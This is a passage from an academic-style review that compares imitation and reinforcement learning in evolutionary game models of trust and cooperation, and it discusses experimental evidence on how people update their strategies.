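This test does not isolate the effect of repeated meetings, because the players also explore five times as often as those in *Decoding trust*, they differ in their attitudes to losses, and the runs are far shorter. When Guo and colleagues extended three of their simulations to 36,000 rounds, trust continued to fall in two and recovered late in the third, so a long enough run might end differently. Still, the result is what we would expect from the update formula, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that memory and foresight alone can produce trust.

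### Copiers who respond to the past

A fair comparison also gives imitators the same opportunities. They should meet the same partner repeatedly and copy rules for responding to the last round, not fixed actions.

*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) studies a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner a benefit b. A strategy consists of the probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after the partner has cooperated, and after the partner has defected. One hundred players meet in pairs for about a thousand rounds on average and copy each other by the Fermi rule.

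They cooperated 52% of the time when the benefit was three times the cost, and 98% when it was ten times the cost. If people could only defect or cooperate unconditionally, or if each pair met only once, defectors would always earn more and copying would favour them. Repeated meetings therefore account for much of the cooperation here, without any individual learning.

In that version, the copiers compare average payoffs over all rounds and all partners, which requires a lot of information. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore tested the opposite extreme, in which people compare only what each earned in the last round. Cooperation fell to 37% and 51%. When people remembered two or three recent payoffs, it returned nearly to the level reached with complete information.

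Remembering only one payoff makes cooperation harder to sustain because people have to be less forgiving. Suppose everyone cooperates with cooperators and forgives a defection with probability f. If another round is very likely and people have complete information, a lone defector earns about fb per round and a cooperator earns b − c. Cooperation is then stable if f is below 1 − c/b, which is 0.67 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If only the last round counts and people always copy whoever earned more in it, a defector looks successful whenever the partner has just forgiven them. Cooperation is then stable only if defections are forgiven less than half the time, however large the benefit.

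Something similar happens in the trust game. Liu and Chen (2022), in *Conditional investment strategy in evolutionary trust games with repeated group interactions*, simulated 100 people who form random groups of four and copy each other by the Fermi rule. Each person is an investor, an honest trustee or a betrayer. The investors always invest in the first round and continue only if the group contains at least a certain number of honest trustees. A group plays five rounds on average. (The formula printed for this average gives 1.25, but the values tested suggest that this is a misprint.)

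If investors always continued investing, betrayers and honest trustees made up most of the population, and betrayers were more common. If investors required two honest trustees to continue, the population spent most of its time with many investors and honest trustees and few betrayers. If they required four, investment always stopped after one round, because a group of four that includes an investor can't have four honest trustees, and betrayers became common again.

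An example shows why the middle rule works. In a group with two investors and two trustees, one of whom is honest, the other trustee earns more by being honest too. If this trustee is honest, the investors continue, and the trustee earns 6 in each of five rounds, or 30 in total. A trustee who betrays them earns 8 in the first round and nothing afterwards. The result held even when betrayal paid 66% more per round than honesty.

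Investors in Liu and Chen's model can pay a small fee to learn exactly how many trustees are honest, which is an unrealistic advantage. A trustor in *Decoding trust* has to work this out from the last round. But Liu and Chen's model shows that copying can sustain trust when investors respond to how trustees behave.

### A like-for-like comparison

The trust-game results now fill all four combinations of learning rule and type of meeting.

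| Learning rule | Partners keep changing | The same people meet again and respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Trust dies out (Kumar and colleagues) | Investors and honest trustees dominate (Liu and Chen) |
| Q-learning | At most 21% successful trust (Guo and colleagues) | More than 60% trusting and honest (*Decoding trust*) |

In this table, trust depends much more on whether the same people meet again than on how they learn. But the models differ in many other ways, so we can't measure the size of each effect from the table. Researchers would need to vary the learning rule and the type of meeting separately in one model, keeping the payoffs the same. Both kinds of learner would need the same possible strategies, the same information about untested trustees, and similar amounts of random behaviour.

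Even then, one difference between the rules would remain. An imitator has to recognise the strategy it copies, but behaviour shows only part of a conditional strategy. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) describes an observer watching a population in which almost everyone defects. Some of these people may defect whatever happens, while others would cooperate if their partner did. As long as nobody cooperates, the observer can't tell the two apart. A Q-learner doesn't have this problem, because it builds its rule from its own experience.

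The confusion can help cooperation. Kim and colleagues' observers choose the best reply to what they believe others are doing. If they consider three possible explanations for universal defection equally likely, and cooperating costs less than about 48% of the benefit it gives, their best choice is a strategy that can sustain cooperation. If they knew that everyone defects unconditionally, they would defect too. The result does not carry over directly to the Fermi rule, because these observers calculate their best reply instead of copying high earners.

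### How long the learning takes

Zheng and colleagues ran their two-player simulations for up to 100 million rounds, and behaviour became stable only after about a million. A laboratory session has time for perhaps a few dozen rounds. If a round took ten seconds, a million rounds would take almost four months without a break.

The model's players learn about one partner, and a million rounds with the same person would mean 34 trust decisions a day for 80 years. Even if people learn to trust over a lifetime and bring that trust to the laboratory, the model would need a way to carry lessons from one partner to another to explain how they treat a stranger. The ring of 50 players doesn't provide one, since each player treats each neighbour separately.

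Learning can be faster than this. In *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt*, an early study of Q-learning and trust, Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues (2002) gave a learner 500 rounds against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In the stag hunt, cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, so a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner. Mutual cooperation became the usual outcome when the opponent began by cooperating and then repeated the learner's last move. Two players who learn at the same time have a harder task, because what each has learned goes out of date as the other changes.

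Studies that don't use Q-learning also use long runs. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated 10 million opportunities to change strategy. That number is easier to accept in their model than in a model of two people, because theirs describes a whole population over many generations of behaviour.

### The same pattern in games of cooperation

Q-learning leads to similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Zheng and colleagues review a two-player study from 2023 that used the payoffs given at the start of this account. Cooperation was high when players had a long memory and cared about the future, moderate when they had a long memory but cared little about it, and absent when they forgot quickly. Players sustained cooperation with the win-stay-lose-shift strategy, which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

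Here too, the conditions are those of a repeated game. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. (T and R do not stand for trust and reciprocation here.) *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) shows that Q-learners can settle on win-stay-lose-shift if T + P is less than 2R and γ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P). They can settle on a strategy that never returns to cooperation after a defection if γ is greater than (T − R)/(T − P). With the payoffs of the 2023 study (T = 1.2, R = 1 and P = 0), these thresholds are 0.2 and about 0.17. With the trustee's payoffs from the trust game, they become ω/(1 − ω) and ω, the two conditions for honesty from the earlier calculation.

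*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) cites a proof about Q-learners that remember one round. If they update their values from extremely large batches of experience, each switches to the best reply to the other's current strategy. This kind of learning can change which strategies the players use, but it does not change what is profitable in the repeated game.

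The 2026 review describes a direct comparison of Q-learning and the Fermi rule in the public goods game on a lattice. Q-learners began to cooperate at a much lower value of r/N than imitators did, and the option of staying out of the game lowered this threshold further. This is better evidence for a difference between the rules, since both kinds of player have fixed neighbours. But part of the Q-learners' advantage may again come from being able to respond to their neighbours. They could see whether cooperators or defectors were more common around them, while the imitators copied an unconditional choice to contribute or not.

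Individual learners don't always increase cooperation when they share a population with imitators. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues combined Fermi imitators with reinforcement learners on networks where agents interact in groups. The learners raised cooperation when the temptation to defect was strong but lowered it when the temptation was weak.

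### Adding reputation to Q-learning

Two recent models of the trust game give Q-learners outside help in the form of reputation. Zhu, Xing and Xia (2025) placed the learners on a lattice and gave them reputations that follow a second-order norm, which judges an action partly by the reputation of the person it affects. According to Zheng and colleagues, a more diverse mix of strategies survived than under the Fermi rule, and the group's total wealth could rise even when the temptation to betray was high. Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to networks of larger groups, where reputation considerably increased both trust and wealth.

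It makes sense that reputation helps Q-learners. When partners change, a trustee can expect the same future payoff whether it is honest or betrays its partner, unless the next trustor can see its reputation. But reputation also produces trust among imitators for the same reason, so these models support the view that trustees need to face consequences and give little reason to credit Q-learning itself for the trust. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, reputation produces trust only when it is worth more to trustees than the money they can make by ruining it.

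### What the review itself concedes

The 2026 review is more cautious in its conclusion than in its discussion of trust. Zheng and colleagues write that the basic principles of reinforcement learning as a theory of social behaviour still lack enough direct experimental validation. They also accept that other models of learning or limited rationality may reproduce the same behaviour, and call for systematic comparisons of how well the models fit and predict the data.

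Their third concern is the choice of states. A model with too few states leaves out information that people would use, while one with too many requires more memory and practice than people have. The trust results can depend heavily on this choice. Including the partner's last move in the state makes honesty profitable, and revealing what an untested trustee would have done makes it easy to recover from distrust.

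The experimental evidence the review cites for trust comes from repeated games, in which experienced players trusted much less when they knew the game had a fixed end. This fits a Q-learner with a large γ, but it fits equally well with people who have never learned in this way but understand that a partner with no future business to lose has no reason to be honest.

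## Which way of learning would itself survive selection?

Copying survives selection only while some people still learn for themselves. Learning that aims only at one's own payoff can also lose out, because in lasting partnerships it does worse than a rule that takes the partner's payoff into account. Unlike the models discussed so far, which treat the learning rule as fixed, the models in this section let rules spread or disappear according to how well people do with them.

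### When does copying pay?

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) compares copying with trial and error using the example of a rat's diet. A rat that tastes everything will sometimes eat poison. It can avoid most of that risk by eating only what an older rat eats, but then it can't discover new foods.

In Rogers's model, the environment has two possible states, and a different behaviour suits each one. The right behaviour adds b to a baseline fitness w, and the wrong one subtracts b. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but searching for it reduces their gain by a fraction c, so their fitness is w + b(1 − c). Copiers adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation without this loss. In each generation, the state of the environment is redrawn with probability u, with both states equally likely.

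A copier may copy another copier, who copied someone else, and so on back to a person who learned from the environment. If z is the share of copiers, the original discovery is t generations old with probability z^(t−1) × (1 − z). The environment has not been reshuffled since then with probability (1 − u)^t. After a reshuffle, the copied behaviour is right only half the time, so its average benefit is zero. Adding up all possible ages gives a copier a fitness of

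w + b(1 − z)(1 − u) / (1 − z(1 − u))

The table shows the result for w = b = 1, c = 0.5 and u = 0.2.

| Share of copiers | Copier's fitness | Individual learner's fitness | Population average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 45% | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.29 | 1.50 | 1.31 |

Copiers become more common until they make up 75% of the population, at which point they and individual learners do equally well. The population is then no better off than before anyone copied, a result now known as Rogers' paradox. The population does best on average when about 45% copy, but copiers still do better than individual learners at that point, so they continue to spread.

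The paradox depends on the environment changing. When the tutorial *Model 18* simulates a similar model with a constant environment, copiers replace almost everyone and average fitness rises. It also depends on people using only one way of learning. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* cites work by Enquist and colleagues on people who copy first and learn for themselves only if the result is unsatisfactory. This strategy outcompetes both pure types. If everyone in the example used it, a copied behaviour would be wrong only 10% of the time, and average fitness would be 1.95. (This assumes that people notice a mistake before it does any harm.)

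Checking copied behavior works here because a bad choice hurts the person who makes it. But a trustee who copied betrayal and then checked the result would find that betrayal had benefited them greatly.

### Copying when nobody loses by it

Rogers warns that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour because it assumes that a behaviour's value doesn't depend on what others do. The model suits problems that have a right answer, where one person's success doesn't reduce anyone else's.

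In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) tested copying on such a problem with 606 participants. Participants had to guess the majority colour in an urn containing six balls of one colour and four of another. In the main experiment, they played in groups of eight for 20 rounds. In each round, each participant saw one new draw and could revise their guess.

In one version, everyone could see all the draws, and in another they could also see everyone's past guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, so perfectly rational participants would have ignored them. Nevertheless, participants who saw them made about 5% more correct guesses. They relied on others mainly when the draws were close to evenly split. In those cases, 79% chose the colour that had come up more often, compared with 73% of those who saw only the draws.

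Copying the majority probably helps because people make different mistakes. If seven others each pick the more common colour with probability 0.73, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will pick it 91% of the time. Real mistakes are not fully independent, so the benefit of copying is smaller.

Agranov and colleagues also ran versions in which people saw only their own draws. Seeing others' guesses helped here too, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although larger groups did better when all the draws were public. As in Rogers's model, extra people add less when they base much of what they do on what others have done.

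The participants saw guesses but not earnings, so they weren't copying others based on their earnings, as in the Moran process or the Fermi rule. The experiment shows that copying can be a sensible habit, which people might bring to games where it has worse effects.

### Copying when interests conflict

*Group level effects of social versus individual learning* (Jost and Li, 2013) studies imitators in a bargaining game between buyers and sellers. A buyer offers a price between 0 and 50, and a seller names the lowest price they will take. If the offer is high enough, the seller gets the price they asked for and the buyer keeps 50 minus the offer. Otherwise both get nothing.

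Individual learners chose each offer from a table that told them how to respond to their last partner's offer, and selection improved these tables over the generations. Imitators copied offers from others in their own population. When half of the sellers started as imitators and all buyers were individual learners, the price settled at 27, favoring the sellers over the even split of 25. The buyers had the advantage when the imitators were in their population instead.

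Copying benefited the group that used it, but in this game a higher price for sellers means less for buyers. Copying the best-paid neighbour was the most successful of ten ways of copying. It helps to win a larger share of the total but doesn't increase the total.

The share of imitators rose from 50% to 88%, fell to 43%, recovered to 65%, dropped to 22%, and then reached 100% after about 170 generations. Jost and Li attribute the final takeover to chance, since the price had already settled and neither type had an average advantage. But neutral drift alone seems too slow to explain it. In a population of 1,000, drift would typically change a share by about ten percentage points in 30 generations, and the imitators went from 22% to 100% in that time. They may have had a temporary advantage, perhaps because many of them copied the same successful offer.

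Copying a high earner can also be self-defeating, as the spread of betrayal in the trust game showed.

### Learners who consider their partner's payoff

Individual learners have a different weakness when interests conflict. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) studied pairs who play about a thousand rounds on average. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. At each learning step, a player considers changing one of these probabilities by up to 0.1.

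A selfish learner accepts the change if it would raise their own payoff against the partner's current strategy. This rule is introspection under strong selection, applied to conditional strategies.

McAvoy and colleagues compare it with "fairness-mediated team learning", or FMTL. An FMTL learner considers the same changes, but accepts one either because it raises the pair's total payoff or because it narrows the gap between the two payoffs. The probability of judging by the total is

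exp(−gap² / (2σ²))

where σ is the learner's tolerance of inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value in the main example, this probability is 1 when payoffs are equal, 61% when the gap is 0.1, and only about 1% when it is 0.3. The rule belongs to neither family, since the learner doesn't copy anyone but does look at the partner's payoff.

In the main example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Two selfish learners who started with random strategies mostly settled on mutual defection, and ended up cooperating in about 6% of runs. When just one of them used FMTL, most pairs ended up cooperating.

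The difference is clearest when both players start by always defecting. A selfish learner can only lose by cooperating with someone who always defects, so two selfish learners keep defecting. When payoffs are equal but low, an FMTL learner starts to cooperate occasionally, because this raises the players' combined payoff. If the partner then earns more than the learner, the learner looks for changes that narrow the gap, such as cooperating less after the partner defects. The learner's cooperation comes to depend on the partner's, and at some point even a selfish partner earns more by cooperating.

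FMTL needs both of its aims, fairness and a high total payoff. A learner that aimed only for a high total was exploited, and one that aimed only for fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness worked no better than selfishness alone.

### Which of these rules spreads?

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete under the replicator equation, using the average payoffs that learners reached after a given number of steps. In the main example, selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 steps to learn. Between about 20 and 60 steps, the outcome depended on which rule was more common at the start. With more than about 60 steps, FMTL spread from one player in a thousand to the whole population.

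Selfish learners can die out even though they never earn less than an FMTL partner. In a population of selfish learners, most pairs earn close to nothing, while a rare FMTL learner and their selfish partner earn close to 1 each. Hardly any selfish learners have such a partner, so on average they earn less than FMTL learners.

With enough time to learn, FMTL also took over in the other versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in the stag hunt, and in one version of the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, cooperating is the best reply to a defector. Selfish learning could survive in the version of snowdrift where taking turns gives the highest total payoff, and in the hero game, where players do best by choosing different actions but disagree about who should do which. In these two games, selfish learners tend to reach the highest total payoff, though they may divide it unequally. Selection in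 this model depends on average payoffs, so the inequality doesn't put selfish learning at a disadvantage.

One limitation is that McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for each game, usually to maximise the FMTL learner's payoff, although they report similar results with a single value. They also tested FMTL mainly against selfish learning, so another rule might displace it in turn. An FMTL learner also has to judge how each change would affect both players.

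FMTL's advantage doesn't depend on introspection. In the preprint *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy and colleagues report that FMTL also leads to better outcomes in a version of the model where 100 people learn by Fermi imitation, with either selfish or FMTL aims. In these models, what people want from a strategy seems to matter more than whether they copy it or work it out.

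### Would such a learner repay trust?

We can apply FMTL to a trustee in the standard trust game, though this is our own calculation and not a published result. Betrayal leaves the pair's total payoff at 3 but widens the gap between their payoffs from 0 to 3, so an honest FMTL trustee has no reason to start betraying. A betrayer who is trusted has a reason to become honest, because honesty closes the gap.

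Whether such a trustee would survive selection depends on how long pairs stay together. If partners keep changing and don't know each other's record, an FMTL trustee earns 1.5 from each investment and a selfish one earns 3, so FMTL disappears. In the lasting introspective pair from earlier, the selfish trustee averaged only 0.75 per game because the trustor invested only a third of the time, while an honest trustee whose partner always invests earns 1.5. Concern for fairness can therefore explain honesty towards strangers only if people acquire it in lasting relationships and still act on it elsewhere.

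McAvoy and colleagues also looked for this concern in data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 students played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without knowing that it was one. Whichever program they faced, the students could earn the most by always cooperating. This also led to equal payoffs against a "generous" program, but it left an "extortionate" one well ahead.

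Against the strongest versions of the two programs, students cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time against the generous program but only 33% against the extortionate one. The incentives to cooperate were similar, since the programs' published probabilities imply that always cooperating earned about 8 cents more per round than always defecting against the generous program, and about 9 cents more against the extortionate one. But a student who always cooperated with the extortionate program would have earned about 19 cents a round, while the program earned about 37.

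The difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer. This supports the fairness explanation over the alternative that selfish learners might have found it harder to discover which choices earned more against the extortionate program. Each of these two groups had only 16 students, and the evidence concerns long relationships, not single encounters.

### Models in which people use both kinds of learning

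*Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines introspection with social learning. Players can cooperate, defect or stay out of the game, but some have only two of these options. Each player chooses among their own options by introspection. The sets of options then spread according to how much their users earn, either through the replicator equation or by Fermi imitation on a lattice.

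The table shows average payoffs for two players with the same options. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, while staying out earns 0.25.

| Options of both players | Weak introspection (β = 0.1) | Strong introspection (β = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate or defect | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Cooperate or stay out | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Defect or stay out | 0.19 | 0.24 |

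When introspection is strong, players who can either cooperate or stay out soon settle on mutual cooperation and leave the game when they meet a defector. Players with these two options then take over the population. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater rationality promotes cooperation.

That conclusion is limited because the successful cooperators can't defect. Among players who can either cooperate or defect, stronger introspection eliminates cooperation. The model is relevant to trustors, who can stay out by keeping the money, but it doesn't explain why a trustee who could betray would choose not to.

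### Is an intermediate mix best for cooperation?

Everyone in that model uses both kinds of learning, so it can't show what proportion of each works best. Zheng and colleagues write that studies of mixed rules frequently find a ratio at which cooperation is higher than under either rule alone. Some models produce such a peak, but mixing imitation with individual learning doesn't generally do so.

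In a large well-mixed population where people have two fixed actions and use each of two learning rules some of the time, the change in cooperation is a weighted average of the changes under the two rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mixture therefore can't sustain more cooperation than the better rule would alone, because above that level both rules reduce cooperation.

*Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* (2017) studies imitators and "innovative" players, who can adopt an action without copying it, in a well-mixed population. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T, and everyone else earns nothing. Innovative players cooperated more than imitators when T was above 1 and less when it was below 1. A population split evenly between the two types behaved much more like an all-innovative population than an all-imitator one. This makes sense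 because imitation has little effect when almost everyone already behaves alike.

Cooperation does peak at an intermediate mix in *Emergence of cooperation in a population with bimodal response behaviors* (2022), which combines imitators, who use the Fermi rule, with tit-for-tat players on a lattice. Tit-for-tat players repeat their partner's last move. If everyone plays tit-for-tat, cooperation stays near one half, and if there are too many imitators, clusters of them undermine it. At intermediate ratios, the population can reach full cooperation. Most of the increase comes from the imitators, presumably because tit-for-tat gives cooperators higher payoffs, which makes them worth copying. But tit-for-tat responds to a partner's actions and not to payoffs, so the peak is another example of reciprocity between neighbours supporting cooperation, and doesn't show that imitators benefit from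 having individual learners around.

Zheng and colleagues also cite two studies that combine the Fermi rule with Q-learning in public goods games on spatial networks. One adds punishment and the other adds feedback from the environment, so it is hard to attribute their results to the mix of rules alone. Xu and colleagues found that adding learners to a population of imitators can even reduce cooperation.

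Mixing ways of learning has a clearer advantage in games that reward people for being different. In the minority game, players choose between two options, and those who pick the less popular one win. Zheng and colleagues describe a model of this game in which some players used Q-learning and others chose from fixed sets of strategies. An intermediate mix of the two made the best use of the available resources. If everyone learns in the same way, they are more likely to crowd into the same option.

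Selection may not produce an intermediate mix of imitation and individual learning, even where that mix is best for the group. In Rogers's model, for example, selection makes copying more common than is best for the population. Most of the models covered here fix the ratio of the two in advance, so they don't show whether people would do better by changing how they learn.

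## Do people in cooperation experiments copy the successful?

Some people copy the successful, but less often than their choices first suggest. When participants see what their neighbours earn, they respond mostly by cooperating less. But cooperation also declines among people who see only their own earnings, and many choices fit neither copying nor learning from one's own payoffs.

The evidence comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which researchers can watch the same person change their behaviour from round to round.

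### Fitting the Fermi curve to real players

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) replaced the simulated players in a typical lattice model with 400 biology students from three German universities. They placed the students in groups of 16 on 25 separate 4×4 grids, each with its opposite edges joined so everyone had four neighbours.

In each of 25 rounds, a student either cooperated with all four neighbours or defected against all four. When two cooperators met, each earned €0.30, and when two defectors met, each earned €0.10. A defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40, and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, students saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten the computer gave everyone a new position each round.

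With these payoffs, defecting earns €0.40 more per round than cooperating, whatever the neighbours do. Someone who copies successful neighbours can still get the impression that cooperating earns more, because a cooperator out-earns any defector who has at least two fewer cooperating neighbours.

The researchers compared each student's payoff with that of the best-paid neighbour who had made the opposite choice, and fitted the Fermi curve to the rate of switching. The best fit was β = 1.20, with payoffs in euros. According to this curve, a student switches 65% of the time if the neighbour earned €0.50 more, and 35% if €0.50 less. Even with a gap of €1.60, the most anyone could earn in a round, a student switches only 87% of the time. In the simulation by Kumar and colleagues in which trust died out, a typical payoff gap led to copying 99.3% of the time.

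The students responded to payoffs, but much less strongly than simulated copiers usually do. Traulsen and colleagues add that the response was still too strong to safely apply results derived for very weak selection.

Cooperators and defectors also switched at different rates, which a single curve does not show. When the researchers fitted a separate curve to each group, cooperators whose payoff equalled their neighbour's switched about 53% of the time, while defectors in the same position switched only 31% of the time. Under the standard Fermi rule, both would switch 50% of the time.

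The result hardest to reconcile with copying models comes from 1,445 decisions by students who had made the same choice as all four of their neighbours. A student who only copied neighbours would never switch in that position, but cooperators switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%. Most models treat such spontaneous changes as rare mutations.

### Why 62% is not the share of copiers

At the start of the experiment, 62% of choices matched what a student would have done by copying the best-paid person in the neighbourhood (or by repeating their own choice if they were that person). Since there are only two actions, a student who chose by tossing a coin would also match half the time, so 62% can't be read as the share of students who were copying.

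Traulsen and colleagues allow for this in their model. If 38% of choices go against the copying rule, and random choices are equally likely to go either way, another 38% must agree with the rule by chance. So 76% of early choices are random and only 24% come from copying. The random share then shrinks by about 4% of its value each round, to roughly 30% by the end.

The figure of 76% depends on the assumption that people who don't copy are equally likely to cooperate or defect, which is unlikely to be quite right. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and noticed that the best-paid neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defects looks like a copier, whatever their reason. If defection is the best-paid choice in 95% of neighbourhoods and people defect 75% of the time regardless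 of what their neighbours do, their choices will match the copying rule about 73% of the time.

A better test keeps each person's sequence of choices but assigns them random neighbours in the data, so any remaining match with the copying rule must be a coincidence. In the reanalysis, about 75% of real choices matched the copying rule, slightly more than in the shuffled data, and the difference was statistically significant.

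*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with 169 people in Madrid. More than 70% of choices matched what participants would have done by copying their best-paid neighbour, but that was no more than chance would produce. No participant wrote in the final questionnaire that they had copied that neighbour. The researchers think it plausible that people don't simply follow this rule, which was used in the classic lattice simulations where cooperation thrived, but they accept that their test can't definitely exclude it.

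### Moody conditional cooperation

The Madrid participants occupied a 13×13 grid, each with eight neighbours. From each neighbour, a participant earned 7 cents if both cooperated, 10 cents if only the neighbour cooperated, and nothing if the neighbour defected. They played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds in which the computer reshuffled everyone every round, then 58 rounds with a new set of fixed neighbours.

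Grujić and colleagues found that a person's next choice depended on their own last choice and on how many neighbours had cooperated. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected seldom cooperated, and if anything did so less when more of their neighbours had. The researchers called this moody conditional cooperation because people seem to reciprocate cooperation only when they are already in a cooperative mood.

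Not everyone behaved like this, as the number of people of each type shows.

| Type | First part, fixed neighbours | Second part, reshuffled | Third part, fixed neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always or mostly cooperate | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Always or mostly defect | 41 | 74 | 69 |

A simulation in which everyone followed the average moody rule produced about the right level of cooperation but made people's earnings far too similar. Adding the stubborn cooperators and defectors fixed this.

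The pattern helps explain why fixed neighbours did so little for cooperation. In Madrid, cooperation with fixed neighbours started above 50% but fell within about 25 rounds to around the 20% seen with reshuffled neighbours. Among the German students, 70% cooperated in the first round with fixed neighbours and 71% with changing ones, and the two rates stayed close as they declined. In lattice models, fixed neighbours increase cooperation because cooperators form clusters and copying keeps these clusters intact. The clusters break up if a quarter of people change their minds even when all their neighbours agree with them.

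Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, add that exploration prevents this kind of cooperation over the time an experiment can last. But when Grujić and colleagues simulated much larger grids with the rules they had fitted to the German data, fixed neighbours still made no difference. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, found the same for simulated mixtures of cooperators, defectors and moody cooperators.

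The Madrid results suggest that moody cooperation is a form of reciprocity, because people stopped rewarding cooperation once their neighbours changed every round. In the German data, however, the moody pattern was just as clear when neighbours changed. The students couldn't see their new neighbours' earlier choices, so they seemed to be responding to people they had probably just left. Perhaps they hadn't yet learned that responding to former neighbours was pointless, whereas the Madrid participants had already played 47 rounds before the reshuffling began. Or they may have been responding to their own earnings rather than their neighbours' choices.

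### How a learner can look like a reciprocator

*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) simulates 100 learners on a grid who never see what anyone else does. Each learner has a probability of cooperating and a target payoff. It becomes more likely to repeat its last action if its average payoff from its four neighbours is above the target, and less likely if it is below. The rule combines the target used in aspiration dynamics with the gradual adjustment of Cross learning.

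The table gives the calculated chance that such a learner cooperates in the next round. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The learner starts with an even chance of cooperating and has a target of 0.5. It responds to payoffs with a sensitivity of 0.4, and 20% of the time it does the opposite of what it intended.

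| Neighbours who cooperated | After cooperating | After defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of 4 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 of 4 | 61% | 27% |
| All 4 | 73% | 22% |

This is moody conditional cooperation, produced by a learner that knows nothing about its neighbours. When they cooperate, its payoff rises, and a high payoff makes it more likely to repeat whatever it has just done.

The simulations reproduced the human pattern only when the target lay between 0, the payoff of a lone cooperator, and 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Targets between 1 and 3 didn't reproduce it. They correspond to win-stay-lose-shift, the strategy with which Q-learners sustained cooperation. If people behave like the learners that matched the human pattern, they are content with mutual defection. This matters for trust too, because the aspiration model in which a fixed pair reached full trust needed a trustor who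 was dissatisfied with keeping the money.

Cimini and Sánchez (2014) had earlier compared several update rules in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* and found that only reinforcement learning made moody cooperation evolutionarily stable. Ezaki and colleagues object that this model doesn't explain how moodiness arises, because its learners choose among rules that are already moody. Their own model explains moodiness without building it into the rules.

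Both papers show that learning could produce the pattern. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) tested whether learning describes individual choices. The researchers had 200 Japanese students play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game in groups of four. Half of the students kept the same group throughout each game, and half joined a new one every round.

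The researchers then fitted four rules to the choices. The first responds only to how much others cooperated, and the second also responds to the player's own last choice. The third is the target-based rule above, and the fourth chooses between actions using a running score of what each has earned. The table gives the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a rule fits and adds a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower numbers are better, and only numbers in the same row can be compared.

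| Game | Conditional | Moody | Target-based learning | Running scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma, same group | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, new groups | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods, same group | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, new groups | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

A learning rule fits best in three of the four rows and the moody rule in one. Horita and colleagues conclude that the moody rule and the learning rules are about equally accurate.

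I would be cautious about counting even this as evidence for learning from payoffs. In the fitted target-based rule, the target was below the lowest possible payoff, so every outcome made people more likely to repeat what they had just done. That is close to plain habit. The rule also lets each person's probability of cooperating drift towards whatever they usually do, whereas the moody rule uses only the previous round and is the same for everyone. The learning rules may therefore fit better partly because some people are stubborn, as in Madrid.

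None of the four rules involves copying high earners, so the comparison can't show whether people do that.

The students' behaviour also differed from the earlier pattern in two ways. Those in fixed groups became more cooperative when others cooperated, even if they had just defected themselves, and fixed groups cooperated more than reshuffled ones. This might be because everyone in a group of four plays with everyone else, so a defection affects the same three people who can retaliate. On a grid, each neighbour also reacts to several people the player never meets. Horita and colleagues consider the reason for the difference unclear.

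### Why the same choices fit several rules

Take a German student who cooperated while all four neighbours defected. The student earned nothing, and each neighbour earned at least €0.70. In the next round the student defects, which several rules predict:

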